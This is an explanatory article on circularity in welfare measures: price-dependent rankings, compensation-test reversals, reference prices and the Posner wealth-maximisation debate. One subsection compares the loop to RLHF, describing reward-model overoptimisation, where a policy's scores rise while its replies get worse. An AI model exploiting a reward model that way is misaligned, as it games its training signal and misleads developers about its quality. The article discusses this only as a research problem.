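# Circularity in welfare measures used to choose among rules and policies

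## What it means for a welfare measure to depend on the rule it judges

A welfare measure is any procedure that scores rules (laws, institutions or public policies) by how well off people are under them. Most such measures value a rule's effects in money, by adding up what the effects are worth at market prices or what people would pay for them. But prices, and what people can and want to pay, depend on the rules in force, so acting on a ranking of rules can change the ranking. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about when such a measure can still guide a choice.

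Suppose a valley has one reservoir. The present law gives most of the water to orchards, and the farms grow 40 tonnes of grain and 100 tonnes of fruit a year. A proposed law would give most of the water to grain fields, and the farms would grow 100 tonnes of grain and 40 tonnes of fruit. Grain is scarce under the orchard law and sells at $300 a tonne, while fruit sells at $200. At those prices the present harvest is worth $32,000 and the harvest under the proposed law would be worth $38,000, so the council adopts the grain law. Grain then becomes plentiful and falls to $200 a tonne, while fruit becomes scarce and rises to $300. At the new prices the grain law's harvest is worth $32,000 and the orchard law's would be worth $38,000. If the council repeats the test, it returns to the orchard law, and a year later the test favors the grain law again.

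Nobody in the valley miscounted, and the switching need not have benefited anyone. If the inhabitants like grain and fruit equally, the two harvests are equally good for them.

Both the harvests and the prices used to value them differ between the laws here, but only the difference in prices causes trouble. The harvests should differ, since a measure that could not register different outcomes would be useless. Had the prices stayed at $300 and $200, the council's answer would have stayed the same. A welfare measure is rule-dependent if the standard it uses to score outcomes, and not only the outcomes themselves, changes with the rule in force.

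### Scores, reference rules and self-endorsement

The notation V(s | r) separates the two kinds of dependence. It is the score of rule s, measured using the prices, entitlements or preferences formed under rule r, which is called the reference rule. In the valley, V(grain | orchard) is $38,000 and V(orchard | orchard) is $32,000.

A rule r is self-endorsing if it scores at least as high as every rival on the measure it produces, that is, if V(r | r) ≥ V(s | r) for every rival s. Neither of the valley's laws meets this condition. In a similar idea from voting theory, *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) calls a voting rule "self-maintaining" if voters who use it would not vote to replace it. Every "reasonable" voting rule is self-maintaining in the paper's optimistic case, but almost none is in its pessimistic case. Self-endorsement compares scores rather than votes,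 but it is just as sensitive to the assumptions.

With two rules, A and B, there are three possibilities. The scores below are invented, and each column uses a single reference rule.

**One rule endorses itself: agreement**

| | Reference rule A | Reference rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 10 | 9 |
| Score of B | 7 | 6 |

**Both rules endorse themselves: lock-in**

| | Reference rule A | Reference rule B |
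|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 10 | 6 |
| Score of B | 7 | 9 |

**Neither rule endorses itself: endless switching (the valley, with A as the grain law)**

| | Reference rule A | Reference rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 32 | 38 |
| Score of B | 38 | 32 |

Comparisons are meaningful only down a column, where the standard is the same. Comparing V(A | A) with V(B | B) does not show which rule does better "on its own terms", because the two numbers come from different standards and the gap between them may reflect only that difference.

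Under agreement, the measure depends on the rule, since every score falls by one when B is in force. This does not change which rule is chosen, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores, which is the same in both columns. A chooser who starts from either rule ends up at A and stays there.

Lock-in is worse, because a chooser who starts from A keeps A, one who starts from B keeps B, and each can cite a calculation that supports the rule already in place. *A Tale of Two Formalisms* (Buchanan and Dorf 2021) illustrates this with slavery. Where slavery is legal, supply and demand reflect the ownership of people, so abolition would move quantities in markets across the economy away from the levels that count as efficient. Where everyone is free, legalising slavery would do the same in the other direction. On their account, an efficiency analysis would therefore advise against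 abolition in the first society and against enslavement in the second. They conclude that "every set of laws can be a baseline" that makes itself efficient by definition. That claim is too general, because it implies that every rule endorses itself, and both of the valley's laws fail their own test. Whether lock-in occurs depends on the measure and the rules.

In the switching case, the chooser never settles on a choice. Each switch looks like an improvement by the standard that applies at the time, so checking the arithmetic more carefully will not reveal the problem.

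A unique self-endorsing rule settles the choice between two rules, barring ties, but it may not settle a choice among three or more. Suppose A scores highest when A is in force, C scores highest when B is in force, and B scores highest when C is in force. A is the only self-endorsing rule, but a chooser who starts from B and always switches to the highest-scoring rule alternates between B and C and never reaches A.

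### Willingness to pay and the compensation test

The valley's council valued harvests at market prices. Much of what rules affect, such as clean air or a right to silence at night, has no market price, so analysts use people's own valuations. A person's willingness to pay for something is the most they would give for it, and their willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. In Sunstein's (2013) account, willingness to pay measures both efficiency and wealth, and the legal theorist Richard Posner argued that judges should choose the rules that maximise its total.

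These sums rest on the compensation test, also known as the Kaldor-Hicks test after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* defines the test more exactly. State X beats state Y if some redistribution of the goods in X would leave nobody worse off than in Y and at least one person better off. In *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, the legal scholar Choi (2023) gives the example of a ban on dumping toxic waste in a lake, which harms the factory owner. If the ban costs the owner $60,000 and is worth $90,000 to the neighbours, it passes, because they could pay the owner $70,000 and still be $20,000 ahead. The test does not require them to pay anything.

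The test is popular because it seems to avoid comparing one person's happiness with another's. But it can still be circular, because, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed, it can approve a change and also approve reversing it.

### Three channels from the rule to the measure

A rule that moves wealth between people changes what they buy, and therefore changes prices. Choi observes that in a more unequal society, a Rolls-Royce might cost more and a Toyota less. A dollar then measures different things in the two societies, and adjusting for inflation will not correct this, because relative prices have changed. Wealth also affects the measure directly. Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so adding up these amounts gives people's wishes a weight that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arises from whatever distribution of wealth happens to exist. Buchanan and Dorf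 imagine that Jane has a million dollars she stole from Calvin. Markets will settle at one set of quantities if she keeps the money, and almost certainly at another if the law returns it to him. Each set is "efficient" for its own distribution of wealth.

How much this matters depends on how much the rule changes relative prices. Choi argues that most policies have little effect on relative prices overall. That seems right for a new ladder standard, for example, because V(s | r) will be nearly the same whichever standard is in force. It doesn't hold for the valley's law, which reassigns the main input of an entire economy.

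A rule can change valuations without changing market prices, by settling who owns the thing in dispute. Choi retells an example from the legal theorist Duncan Kennedy in which two people are stranded in a desert with one glass of water that each needs to survive. Whoever owns the glass would not sell it for any sum, so that person's willingness to accept has no upper limit. The other person can offer at most everything he or she owns. The glass is therefore worth more to its owner, whoever that is. This is a pure case of lock-in, because the measure favors whichever assignment the rule has already made.

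Rules also change what people want. Buchanan and Dorf suggest, admitting that they rely on stereotypes, that a better-educated population will buy more violins and fewer banjos. An education policy thus helps shape the tastes that an analyst would later use to judge its results. In a longer example, they trace the sport-utility vehicle to an American fuel-economy law of 1975, under which regulators set a laxer standard for light trucks than for passenger cars. Carmakers responded with family vehicles that met the legal definition of a light truck, and many people came to want them. An analyst would use consumer demand to determine the efficient number of these vehicles, but that demand developed under the law.

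Cost-benefit analysis also has to measure preferences at some moment, and Wolcher argues in *Senseless Kindness* that theory does not settle which moment is correct. Wolcher's literary evidence comes from the novelist Vasily Grossman, who describes people's preferences suddenly reversing when they meet face to face. Preferences recorded before and after such a meeting could support opposite policies.

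Choi replies to the vehicle example that a safety agency deciding whether to require rollover protection can hold everything else fixed, including the laws that made these vehicles popular, and calculate costs and benefits. The answer may be a poor guide to welfare, but it is definite, because V(s | r) is well defined once r is fixed. This reply defeats the charge that such measures are meaningless, but it is less effective against the charge of circularity. Choi describes efficiency analysis as a series of local assessments, each made against the background of its day. The valley's council followed that procedure and still went round in a circle, even though each of its calculations was definite.

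### Reward models and the loop in AI training

A similar loop appears in the training of AI systems. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text in reply to a request. Its policy is its way of choosing outputs, which training adjusts. Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks this method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then ask people which reply they prefer in each of many pairs, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, they train the policy to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In some versions, another AI model compares the replies.

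The reward model turns a request and a reply into a single number. Under the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)), where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if reply 1 scores one point higher, it is about 73%. The reward model is used to save labour, since it removes the need to ask people about every output, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) explains.

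*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a difficulty that then arises in training. As the policy changes, its replies drift away from those that people compared, and the reward model has to score kinds of reply it was not trained on. Its scores may keep rising while the quality of the replies falls, which is called overoptimisation. A common response is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's replies, retrain the reward model on them, train the policy again, and repeat. RLHF is now only one part of the training that turns a raw language model into a product. Lambert discusses it alongside newer methods that reward answers a computer can verify, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

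In the same notation, let r be the policy whose replies people compared, and s any policy that developers want to score. V(s | r) is then the average score of s's replies on the reward model fitted to comparisons of r's replies. The policy r is self-endorsing if no other policy scores higher than r on that reward model.

The likeness may be superficial, though, because a reward model estimates something outside itself, the judgements people would give, whereas no true price of grain lies behind the valley's two prices. A retrained model may estimate the same judgements better, in which case retraining corrects the measure and the movement of scores from round to round is a good sign. The parallel is closer if the judgements themselves change. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, on preference data, lists among the known difficulties that raters' preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on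 context and framing. If the replies people see also affect which replies they come to like, the standard changes with the policy, much as the demand for sport-utility vehicles changed with the law. The parallel therefore needs to be tested, by checking whether the rankings come to agree, lock in an early policy or keep switching when a reward model and a policy reshape each other over many rounds, and whether the resulting policy also does well by a standard from outside the loop.

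## Formal results on compensation tests and reference prices

The valley council's reasoning was circular because it valued harvests at market prices, which changed with the law. The compensation test can be circular even without prices, as Scitovsky showed in 1941. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman later gave a very small example. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) sets it out as a table.

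Ada and Ben live on grain and fruit. The old law leaves Ada with two units of grain and Ben with one unit of fruit. A proposed law would leave Ada with one unit of grain and Ben with two of fruit. Each of them would rather have one unit of each good than two units of either.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Old law | 2 grain | 1 fruit |
| New law | 1 grain | 2 fruit |
| New law, if Ben gave Ada 1 fruit | 1 grain, 1 fruit | 1 fruit |
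| Old law, if Ada gave Ben 1 grain | 1 grain | 1 grain, 1 fruit |

Ben gains from the new law and Ada loses. But if Ben gave Ada a unit of fruit, she would have one unit of each good, which she prefers to her original two of grain, and Ben would still have the one unit of fruit he started with. The new law therefore passes the compensation test. Once it is in force, repealing it also passes, because Ada would gain from repeal and could give Ben a unit of grain. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to two of fruit, and Ada would still have one unit of grain, as she does under the new law.

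Neither gift takes place. If people did pay the compensation, no circle could arise, since each step would help somebody and harm nobody.

The test compares the actual distribution under the law in force with every distribution that the rival law would allow. This gives the rival law an advantage, whichever law it is, and so biases the test toward change. In the example of the glass of water in the desert, the bias favored the status quo because the water was always worth more to its owner.

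### The double test

*The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021) distinguishes the two tests covered by the name Kaldor-Hicks. The preceding example of Ada and Ben illustrates Kaldor's test. A change fails Hicks's test if its opponents could pay its supporters to give it up and still be better off than with the change. Scitovsky's remedy was to require a change to pass both tests.

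Ada and Ben's new law passes Kaldor's test. It fails Hicks's, because under the old law Ada could have given Ben a unit of grain to drop the proposal. Repeal fails Hicks's test in the same way. Neither change passes the double test, so whichever law is in force stays.

No two rules can each beat the other on the double test, but three rules can still form a circle. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, proved that the test is not transitive, meaning that P can beat Q, and Q can beat R, without P beating R. The table gives an invented example in which each rule allows a single redistribution. Its numbers show only each person's order of preference, with higher numbers better.

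| Rule | Actual outcome (Ada, Ben) | After the possible redistribution (Ada, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Q | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| R | 5, 1 | 2, 6 |

P beats Q because redistribution under P can give Ada and Ben 4 each, which is better for both than the 3 each has under Q, while Ben has 5 under P and can get at most 3 under Q. Q beats R because redistribution under Q can give Ada 6 and Ben 2, which is better for both than the 5 and 1 they have under R, while no outcome under R gives both at least 3. R beats P because redistribution under R can give Ada 2 and Ben 6, which is better for both than the 1 and 5 they have under P, while Ada has 5 under R and can get at most 4 under P. A society that starts from R and follows the double test moves to Q, then to P, then back to R.

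A change passes the double index-number test if the new output is worth more than the old at both the old prices and the new ones. The valley's council would have kept its existing law under this test, because the grain law's harvest is worth more than the orchard law's at the orchard law's prices but less at the grain law's own prices. However, Gorman proved that this test can also be intransitive when there are more than two rules. Gorman suspected that many economists had already noticed these results privately, although the results were not generally known.

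Lozada (2024) values goods directly against other goods, without money, and finds similar intransitivities, so neither prices nor money is the cause.

### How often reversals should arise

Just and colleagues argue that practical cases almost never have the features that produce the reversal. They were replying to lawyers and philosophers who treated the reversal as a reason to abandon cost-benefit analysis.

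Their case includes a short proof that uses one good as money. Let WTP be the amount a person would pay for a change, and WTA the amount the person would accept to forgo it, with both negative for people the change harms. The change passes if the sum of the WTPs is above zero. The amount a person would pay to undo the change equals minus their WTA, so the reversal passes only if the sum of the WTAs is below zero. If the good at issue is normal, meaning that people want more of it as they grow richer, each person's WTA is at least as high as their WTP. The sum of the WTAs is then at least as high as the sum of the WTPs, so the change and its reversal cannot both pass.

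The proof is sound, but it does not rule out Coleman's example, because it measures all compensation in a single good, whereas in the example Ben gives fruit and Ada gives grain. Just and colleagues suppose that it does rule the example out when they classify the goods there as inferior for at least one person. But if each person's well-being is (√grain + √fruit)², both goods are normal. One unit of each gives a score of 4, two units of either alone give 2, and the reversal occurs exactly as before.

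The second argument is more useful. If outcomes are efficient given what the economy can produce and goods are normal, reversals can occur only when production possibilities cross, meaning that each rule allows some output the other does not. New technology and infrastructure usually don't meet this condition because they only add possibilities. Where a project can be made larger or smaller, an analyst should compare all its versions instead of two very different ones.

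The valley example illustrates this advice. Suppose the council can divide the water in any proportion, the farms can trade grain for fruit tonne for tonne, and both prices settle at $250 a tonne when the two harvests are equal. An even split of the water yields 70 tonnes of each crop, worth $35,000 in total. At those prices every other division is also worth $35,000, so the even split is self-endorsing and the council can stop there. The council kept switching between the two extremes only because it considered no division between them.

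However, the compensation test cannot rank two efficient outcomes that differ in who gets what, and for many laws that difference is most of what people disagree about. Neither outcome can pass the test against the other because, by definition, no feasible redistribution would make someone better off than under the other outcome and no one worse off.

### Scoring every rule at the same prices

Cost-benefit analysts usually estimate what a change is worth to each person in dollars and add up the results. They can measure that worth in two ways. A person's compensating variation is the amount of money that could be taken from them after the change to leave them as well off as they were before it. Their equivalent variation is the change in income that, at the prices before the change, would make them as well off as the change would.

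Both rest on the expenditure function, e(p, u), which is the smallest income that lets a person reach the level of well-being u at prices p. Let u(s) be the level that person reaches under rule s, let r be the status quo, and let p(r) and p(s) be the prices under each. Then:

- equivalent variation = e(p(r), u(s)) − e(p(r), u(r))
- compensating variation = e(p(s), u(s)) − e(p(s), u(r))

The formulas for equivalent and compensating variation differ only in their prices. Equivalent variation uses status quo prices for every alternative, while compensating variation uses each alternative's own prices.

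We can avoid circularity by choosing r once, keeping it fixed, and defining V(s | r) as the sum of everyone's equivalent variations. Each rule then has one fixed number, so the ranking is transitive: if V(s | r) ≥ V(t | r) and V(t | r) ≥ V(w | r), then V(s | r) ≥ V(w | r). Hammond (1982) says in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, a review of a book by Posner, that this is the only way to keep sums of willingness to pay free of contradiction outside some very special cases. The reference need not be a rule that was ever in force. Hammond (1994), in *Money Metric Measures of Individual and Social Welfare Allowing for Environmental Externalities*, uses any fixed set of prices, together with fixed levels of things that people cannot buy individually, such as clean air.

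Compensating variation cannot reliably rank rules, even for one person. For example, suppose someone always consumes one unit of bread with each unit of wine, and both cost $1 per unit in the status quo. Rule 1 doubles her income. Rule 2 raises her income much more but also triples the price of wine.

| | Status quo | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a pair | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Income | $100 | $200 | $360 |
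| Pairs bought | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Equivalent variation | | $100 | $80 |
| Compensating variation | | $100 | $160 |

She is better off under rule 1, where she gets 100 pairs. Equivalent variation ranks rule 1 first, but compensating variation ranks rule 2 first. Her original 50 pairs would cost $200 at rule 2's prices, which leaves $160 of her $360, but each of those dollars buys half as much bread and wine.

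This problem does not appear when there is only one alternative. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proves that one person's compensating and equivalent variations are both positive exactly when the change is an improvement (Suzumura (1985), *消費者余剰と厚生評価*, or "Consumer's Surplus and Welfare Evaluation", in Japanese). When there are several alternatives, two changes that are equally good for a person must have equal equivalent variations, but their compensating variations may differ. Hammond's review refers readers to a 1980 article by the economists Chipman and Moore on the same subject.

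Suzumura also notes that the compensating variation of a move from r to s is the negative of the equivalent variation of the move from s to r. In the notation used for rules, each person's compensating variation therefore contributes to V(s | s) − V(r | s). Ranking several rules by compensating variation means comparing numbers from different columns of the table, each with its own standard.

In *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) show that the sum across people can be positive even when no actual payments could leave everyone at least as well off and someone better off. The sum takes the new prices as given, but paying the compensation would shift spending between people and so change those prices again.

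The formula for equivalent variation assumes that each person's preferences stay the same under every rule. A law that changes tastes would violate this assumption. The formula also assumes that some change in income could match the effect of the rule. Hammond points out that there may be no such change for a severe enough environmental disaster, just as people may be willing to give up everything they own to avoid a high risk of sudden death.

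### What the reference prices decide

Fixing the prices makes the ranking consistent, but someone still has to choose them. Suppose Cleo cares only for grain and Dan only for fruit. Rule 1 gives Cleo 10 units of grain and Dan 4 units of fruit. Rule 2 gives Cleo 4 and Dan 10.

| Reference prices (grain, fruit) | Score of rule 1 | Score of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $2, $1 | (2 × 10) + (1 × 4) = 24 | (2 × 4) + (1 × 10) = 18 |
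| $1, $2 | (1 × 10) + (2 × 4) = 18 | (1 × 4) + (2 × 10) = 24 |

These scores are the incomes needed at the reference prices, before subtracting the status quo, which would lower both scores in a row by the same amount. Each row gives a transitive ranking, but the two rankings disagree. Doubling the reference price of grain doubles the weight on everything that happens to Cleo, although nothing about Cleo has changed. *Reference-Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions* (Blackorby, Laisney and Schmachtenberg, 1991) gives a version of this example in a footnote and calls the resulting weights on the two people "arbitrary and capricious".

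The footnote adds that, in a case this simple, one could undo the distortion by dividing each person's figure by the relevant price, so that both rules score 14. But this amounts to deciding that a unit of grain for Cleo matters as much as a unit of fruit for Dan. That decision may well be reasonable, but it has to be justified by something other than prices.

If the valley's council fixes its prices while the orchard law is in force, grain is permanently valued at $300 a tonne, and the council moves to the grain law and stays there. If it fixes them while the grain law is in force, it moves to the orchard law and stays there. Fixing prices stops the switching, but the final law now depends on when the council fixed them, and it is the opposite of the law in force at that time.

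Simply adding up equivalent variations also ignores how rich people are, even when prices are fixed. Hammond criticises economists who do this, since they treat a billionaire's pleasure in slightly better wine as equal to life-saving treatment for a poor child whenever the dollar amounts match.

### When the choice of prices does not matter

There are conditions under which every set of reference prices gives the same ranking. For a plain sum of equivalent variations, they go back to Gorman's work in the 1950s. Each person's expenditure function must have the form

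e(p, u) = a(p) + b(p) × u

where a(p) may differ from person to person but b(p) must be the same for everyone. Adding up over people at reference prices q gives the total of the a(q) terms, plus b(q) times the total of the u's. The a(q) terms are the same for every rule, and b(q) is positive, so the order of the rules depends only on the total of the u's. The reference prices drop out.

Blackorby and colleagues prove that the plain sum is independent of reference prices only if preferences have this form, which means that everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way. People may differ in a basic basket they buy first, but after that a pensioner and a billionaire must divide the next dollar in the same proportions between bus fares, rent and wine. Cleo and Dan violate this condition as much as two people can. Blackorby and Donaldson derive a similar condition for consistent sums of compensating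 variations, and conclude that real economies do not meet it.

In 1980 the economist Kevin Roberts asked a broader question, in which the welfare measure need not be a plain sum: when can one ranking of income distributions be right whatever the prices are? Blackorby, Laisney and Schmachtenberg show that, when everyone faces the same prices, some measure based on equivalent incomes gives a ranking that doesn't depend on reference prices exactly when some social welfare function meets Roberts's condition.

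Roberts shows that if a ranking of incomes holds at all prices, multiplying everyone's income by the same factor cannot change it. Doubling all prices and all incomes leaves everyone able to buy just what they could before, so the ranking must stay the same. Since the ranking does not depend on prices, doubling incomes alone must also leave it the same. *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) extends this result to rules that change how many people exist, as public-health projects do. If adding a person with a particular income counts as an improvement, it must still count as one when everyone's income, including the newcomer's, is reduced by the same factor, even if the newcomer's income is then too low for a life worth living. A ranking can avoid this implication only by treating every additional person as a change for the worse,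 however well off.

When tastes differ, multiplying people's equivalent incomes instead of adding them can keep the ranking of rules from depending on the reference prices. At reference prices of $2 and $1, Cleo and Dan have equivalent incomes of 20 and 4 under rule 1, and 8 and 10 under rule 2. Both products are 80. At prices of $1 and $2, the incomes are 10 and 8 under rule 1, and 4 and 20 under rule 2, so both products are again 80. The rules tie at any reference prices because changing the prices multiplies both products by the same number.

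Multiplying individual welfare measures together avoids dependence on reference prices as long as each person divides income between goods in the same proportions whether rich or poor, though these proportions may differ between people. This is a demanding assumption, since richer households generally spend a smaller share of their income on food. Multiplication also implies the ethical view that a given percentage gain matters equally whoever receives it. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, if people may face different prices, a product, possibly with different weights for different people, is the only kind of measure that avoids dependence on reference prices.

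They then apply these results to published studies of tax reform, which had ranked reforms under several degrees of concern about inequality. In the studies by King and by Nichele, only the degree of concern that corresponds to a product gives a ranking that does not depend on reference prices. In a study of Italian taxes and labour supply by Colombino and Del Boca, none does. In a study of French value-added tax that Laisney himself had co-written, only a plain sum does. In each study, the assumptions about how households shop had already restricted how much weight could safely be given to inequality, although that choice looks like an ethical one.

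A more general solution is to write down a social welfare function, an explicit formula for weighing one person's well-being against another's. Hammond proposes measuring a rule's effect in money as the equal payment to every person, at the reference prices, that would raise social welfare by as much as the rule does. A larger payment always means higher social welfare, so changing the reference prices changes the dollar figures but not the ranking of the rules.

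### Many changes, each of them small

Hammond's 1982 review calls the use of fixed reference prices "totally impractical" because, with each further change, the starting point and the values people put on things then become harder to recall. An analyst today would have to estimate how much income a household would need at decades-old prices to be as well off as it is now. Things invented since then have no prices from that time.

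The usual answer is that most changes are too small for the circularity to matter. Posner, whose use of the test Hammond was reviewing, held that even a move from negligence to strict liability for car accidents would change prices too little to prevent a comparison of total wealth before and after. Hammond replied that this is an empirical question and that Posner had offered no figures.

The mathematics partly supports Posner. After their negative results, Blackorby and colleagues add that when a reform changes prices and incomes only slightly, one can expect the ranking to hold over a fairly wide range of reference prices. They mention Patrizi and Rossi's study of value-added tax, in which the reforms did not change prices dramatically and mostly left the distribution of income unchanged. For a single change of that size, using last year's prices instead of this year's is unlikely to change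 the ranking unless the two options were nearly tied.

Small price changes can accumulate over a long series of reforms. If each of a hundred reforms raises the price of grain relative to fruit by 1%, the relative price ends up 170% higher. An agency that kept the original prices would then be weighting people according to scarcities that no longer existed. If it updated its prices after every reform, each comparison would be sensible on its own, but the proof of transitivity would no longer apply, because it requires all the scores to come from the same reference rule. If it updated its prices every ten years, its rankings would be consistent within each decade, but three decades of approved reforms could still bring it back to where it began.

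## The legal dispute over wealth as a guide to assigning rights

In the 1970s Richard Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposed that judges use total willingness to pay to decide who should have which legal rights, a more ambitious use than ranking dams or tax reforms. Critics soon accused him of circular reasoning, because people's rights help determine what they can pay. This objection covers several different arguments, some stronger than others.

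Posner's proposal addressed the problem of how judges could choose legal rules without relying on their own politics. In English-speaking countries, judges make most of the rules of property, contract and accident law. *Law-and-economics from the perspective of critical legal studies* (Kennedy 1998) gives a critic's history of how lawyers have justified those rules. Late nineteenth-century theorists thought they could deduce them from the ideas of property and free contract. By the Second World War, American theorists no longer believed this and told judges to weigh rights, morality and consequences case by case, which left room for a judge's politics. Efficiency looked like a neutral alternative. Judges would choose the rule that created the most value, and legislatures would deal with inequality through taxes and benefits.

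In a 1979 article that he later reworked for his book *The Economics of Justice* (1981), Posner defined a society's wealth as the dollar value of everything in it. A thing's value is what people would pay for it or, if they already own it, what they would demand to give it up. Wealth is broader than national income because it includes things that nobody sells, such as leisure, and consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. But it counts only wishes that people can back with money. Hammond quotes Posner accepting that people who cannot earn a minimum living "are entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless someone with wealth cares about them.

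Posner's instruction to a judge rests on a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining cost nothing, whoever valued a right most would buy it from whoever held it. Since bargaining is costly, the judge should give the right to the party who would have ended up with it. Kennedy illustrates this with cement plants that pollute nearby homes. The residents would pay 10 to stop the fumes, and the plants would ask 20. Because a plant cannot negotiate with every household, a ban would stop production, so the court permits the fumes. The residents are much poorer than under a ban. In theory the legislature compensates them, but Kennedy says legislatures never adjust taxes and benefits to offset a change in private law.

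### Where the first rights come from

Coleman made two objections in *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization* (1980). The first is that wealth cannot be calculated until people already have entitlements. The calculation requires prices, and prices depend on what people have to spend and sell, which depends on their entitlements. The initial entitlements must therefore be assigned on other grounds.

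This difficulty affects one of Posner's arguments. He thought wealth was a better standard than happiness partly because of the "utility monster", a person who enjoys hurting others so much that a utilitarian would have to allow it. He argued that under wealth maximisation the monster can do only what he can afford, and must pay his victims whatever they demand. Hammond objects that young children and animals cannot demand anything. Even adult victims are safe only because they already hold rights over their own bodies. If no one had assigned those rights yet, a rich enough monster might be the highest bidder for them.

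Posner argued that the most important initial right, the right to one's own labour, should go to the worker, who usually values it most. Giving it to anyone else would only create the expense of buying it back. Suppose a free woman works 30 hours a week, earns $30,000 a year, and would not sell control of her life for any sum on offer. If a master owned her labour, he could make her work 60 hours, take the $60,000 she produced and spend $15,000 on her keep. She would own nothing, so she would have to buy her freedom out of future earnings, and matching the $45,000 a year that the master expects would mean still working 60 hours and living on $15,000. She could therefore at best match the master's price, even though she would refuse any offer for her freedom if she already had it.

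Posner relied on the possibility that an enslaved person who would produce more as a free worker could outbid her master. Her freedom would then depend on how much she could produce, which is an odd basis for it.

Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, made a similar argument about labour, but his main objection is more fundamental. In his example, Derek would sell his book for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek. Society is now $1 wealthier by Posner's definition, but Dworkin denied that it is better in any respect. If he was right, judges cannot even treat wealth as one good to balance against fairness. Kennedy agrees, and adds that judges can weigh the waste caused by a bad rule against people's rights only after deciding how much each person's losses matter. Dworkin's objection does not involve circularity, and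 would apply even if prices never changed.

Coleman's first objection has limited force when only one right is in dispute. In an ordinary case, almost all other rights are already in place, so prices exist. The judge can calculate the result with the disputed right in one party's hands, then repeat the calculation with it in the other's. If both calculations favor the same party, the initial assignment does not affect the result. The objection is much stronger against a theory that tries to derive the whole set of rights from wealth, because there are then no existing rights to determine prices.

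### A liability rule that recommends its own repeal

Coleman's second objection applies even if rights and prices already exist. A change in a legal rule may alter prices so much that, measured at the new prices, changing back would increase wealth. His example was the rules on accidents. Under strict liability, people who cause an accident pay for the harm however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took too little care.

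Suppose an economy produces transport and food for a single consumer. The negligence rule keeps transport firms' costs low, and she gets 10 units of transport and 4 of food. Under strict liability, resources move out of transport, and she gets 4 units of transport and 10 of food. The example ignores the injuries. Her well-being equals the quantity of transport times the quantity of food, so it is 40 under either rule.

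The prices follow from her preferences. Under negligence, an extra unit of transport would add 4 to her well-being and an extra unit of food would add 10. She will be content with her bundle only if food costs two and a half times as much as transport, such as $5 for food and $2 for transport. Under strict liability, the same reasoning gives prices of $2 for food and $5 for transport.

| | At negligence prices | At strict-liability prices |
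|---|---|---|
| Negligence: 10 transport, 4 food | (10 × 2) + (4 × 5) = $40 | (10 × 5) + (4 × 2) = $58 |
| Strict liability: 4 transport, 10 food | (4 × 2) + (10 × 5) = $58 | (4 × 5) + (10 × 2) = $40 |

At each rule's prices, adopting the other rule appears to bring an $18 gain, although the consumer is equally well off under both. This leads to the same endless switching as in the valley. In general, a consumer who buys the best bundle she can afford could not have bought an equally good one for less, or she would have done so and kept the difference. At current prices, an equally good alternative is therefore never worth less than her current bundle, and is usually worth more. Even a worse bundle can be worth more: a rule that gave her 4 units of transport and 8 of food would cut her well-being from 40 to 32, but at negligence prices that bundle is worth $48, compared with $40 for her current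 one.

Posner can answer this version of the objection, because his definition counts consumer surplus. The price of $5 is what the consumer would pay for a little more food when she has only 4 units, and each further unit is worth less to her. The right measure is the income she would need, at negligence prices, to be as well off as strict liability would make her. She would need $40, which she already has, so the move gains her nothing. Measured at strict-liability prices, the move back gains her nothing either.

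Counting surplus does not help when there are several people. Suppose Eve spends her whole income of $20 on transport and Frank spends his $20 on food. Total quantities and prices under each rule are the same as before. Eve buys 10 units of transport under negligence and 4 under strict liability, while Frank buys 4 units of food under negligence and 10 under strict liability.

The table values each change by equivalent variation, which uses the old prices, and by compensating variation, which uses the new ones.

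| Change and measure | Eve | Frank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence to strict liability, equivalent variation | −$12 | +$30 | +$18 |
| Negligence to strict liability, compensating variation | −$30 | +$12 | −$18 |
| Strict liability to negligence, equivalent variation | +$30 | −$12 | +$18 |
| Strict liability to negligence, compensating variation | +$12 | −$30 | −$18 |

The move to strict liability raises the price of transport from $2 to $5, so Eve's $20 buys 4 units instead of 10. At the old prices, 4 units would cost $8, so for her the move is like losing $12. At the new prices, her former 10 units would cost $50, so she would demand $30 on top of her $20. The move also lowers the price of food from $5 to $2, so Frank's $20 buys 10 units instead of 4. At the old prices, 10 units would cost $50, so his gain is worth $30 of extra income. At the new prices, his former 4 units cost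 only $8, so he would pay at most $12 for the change.

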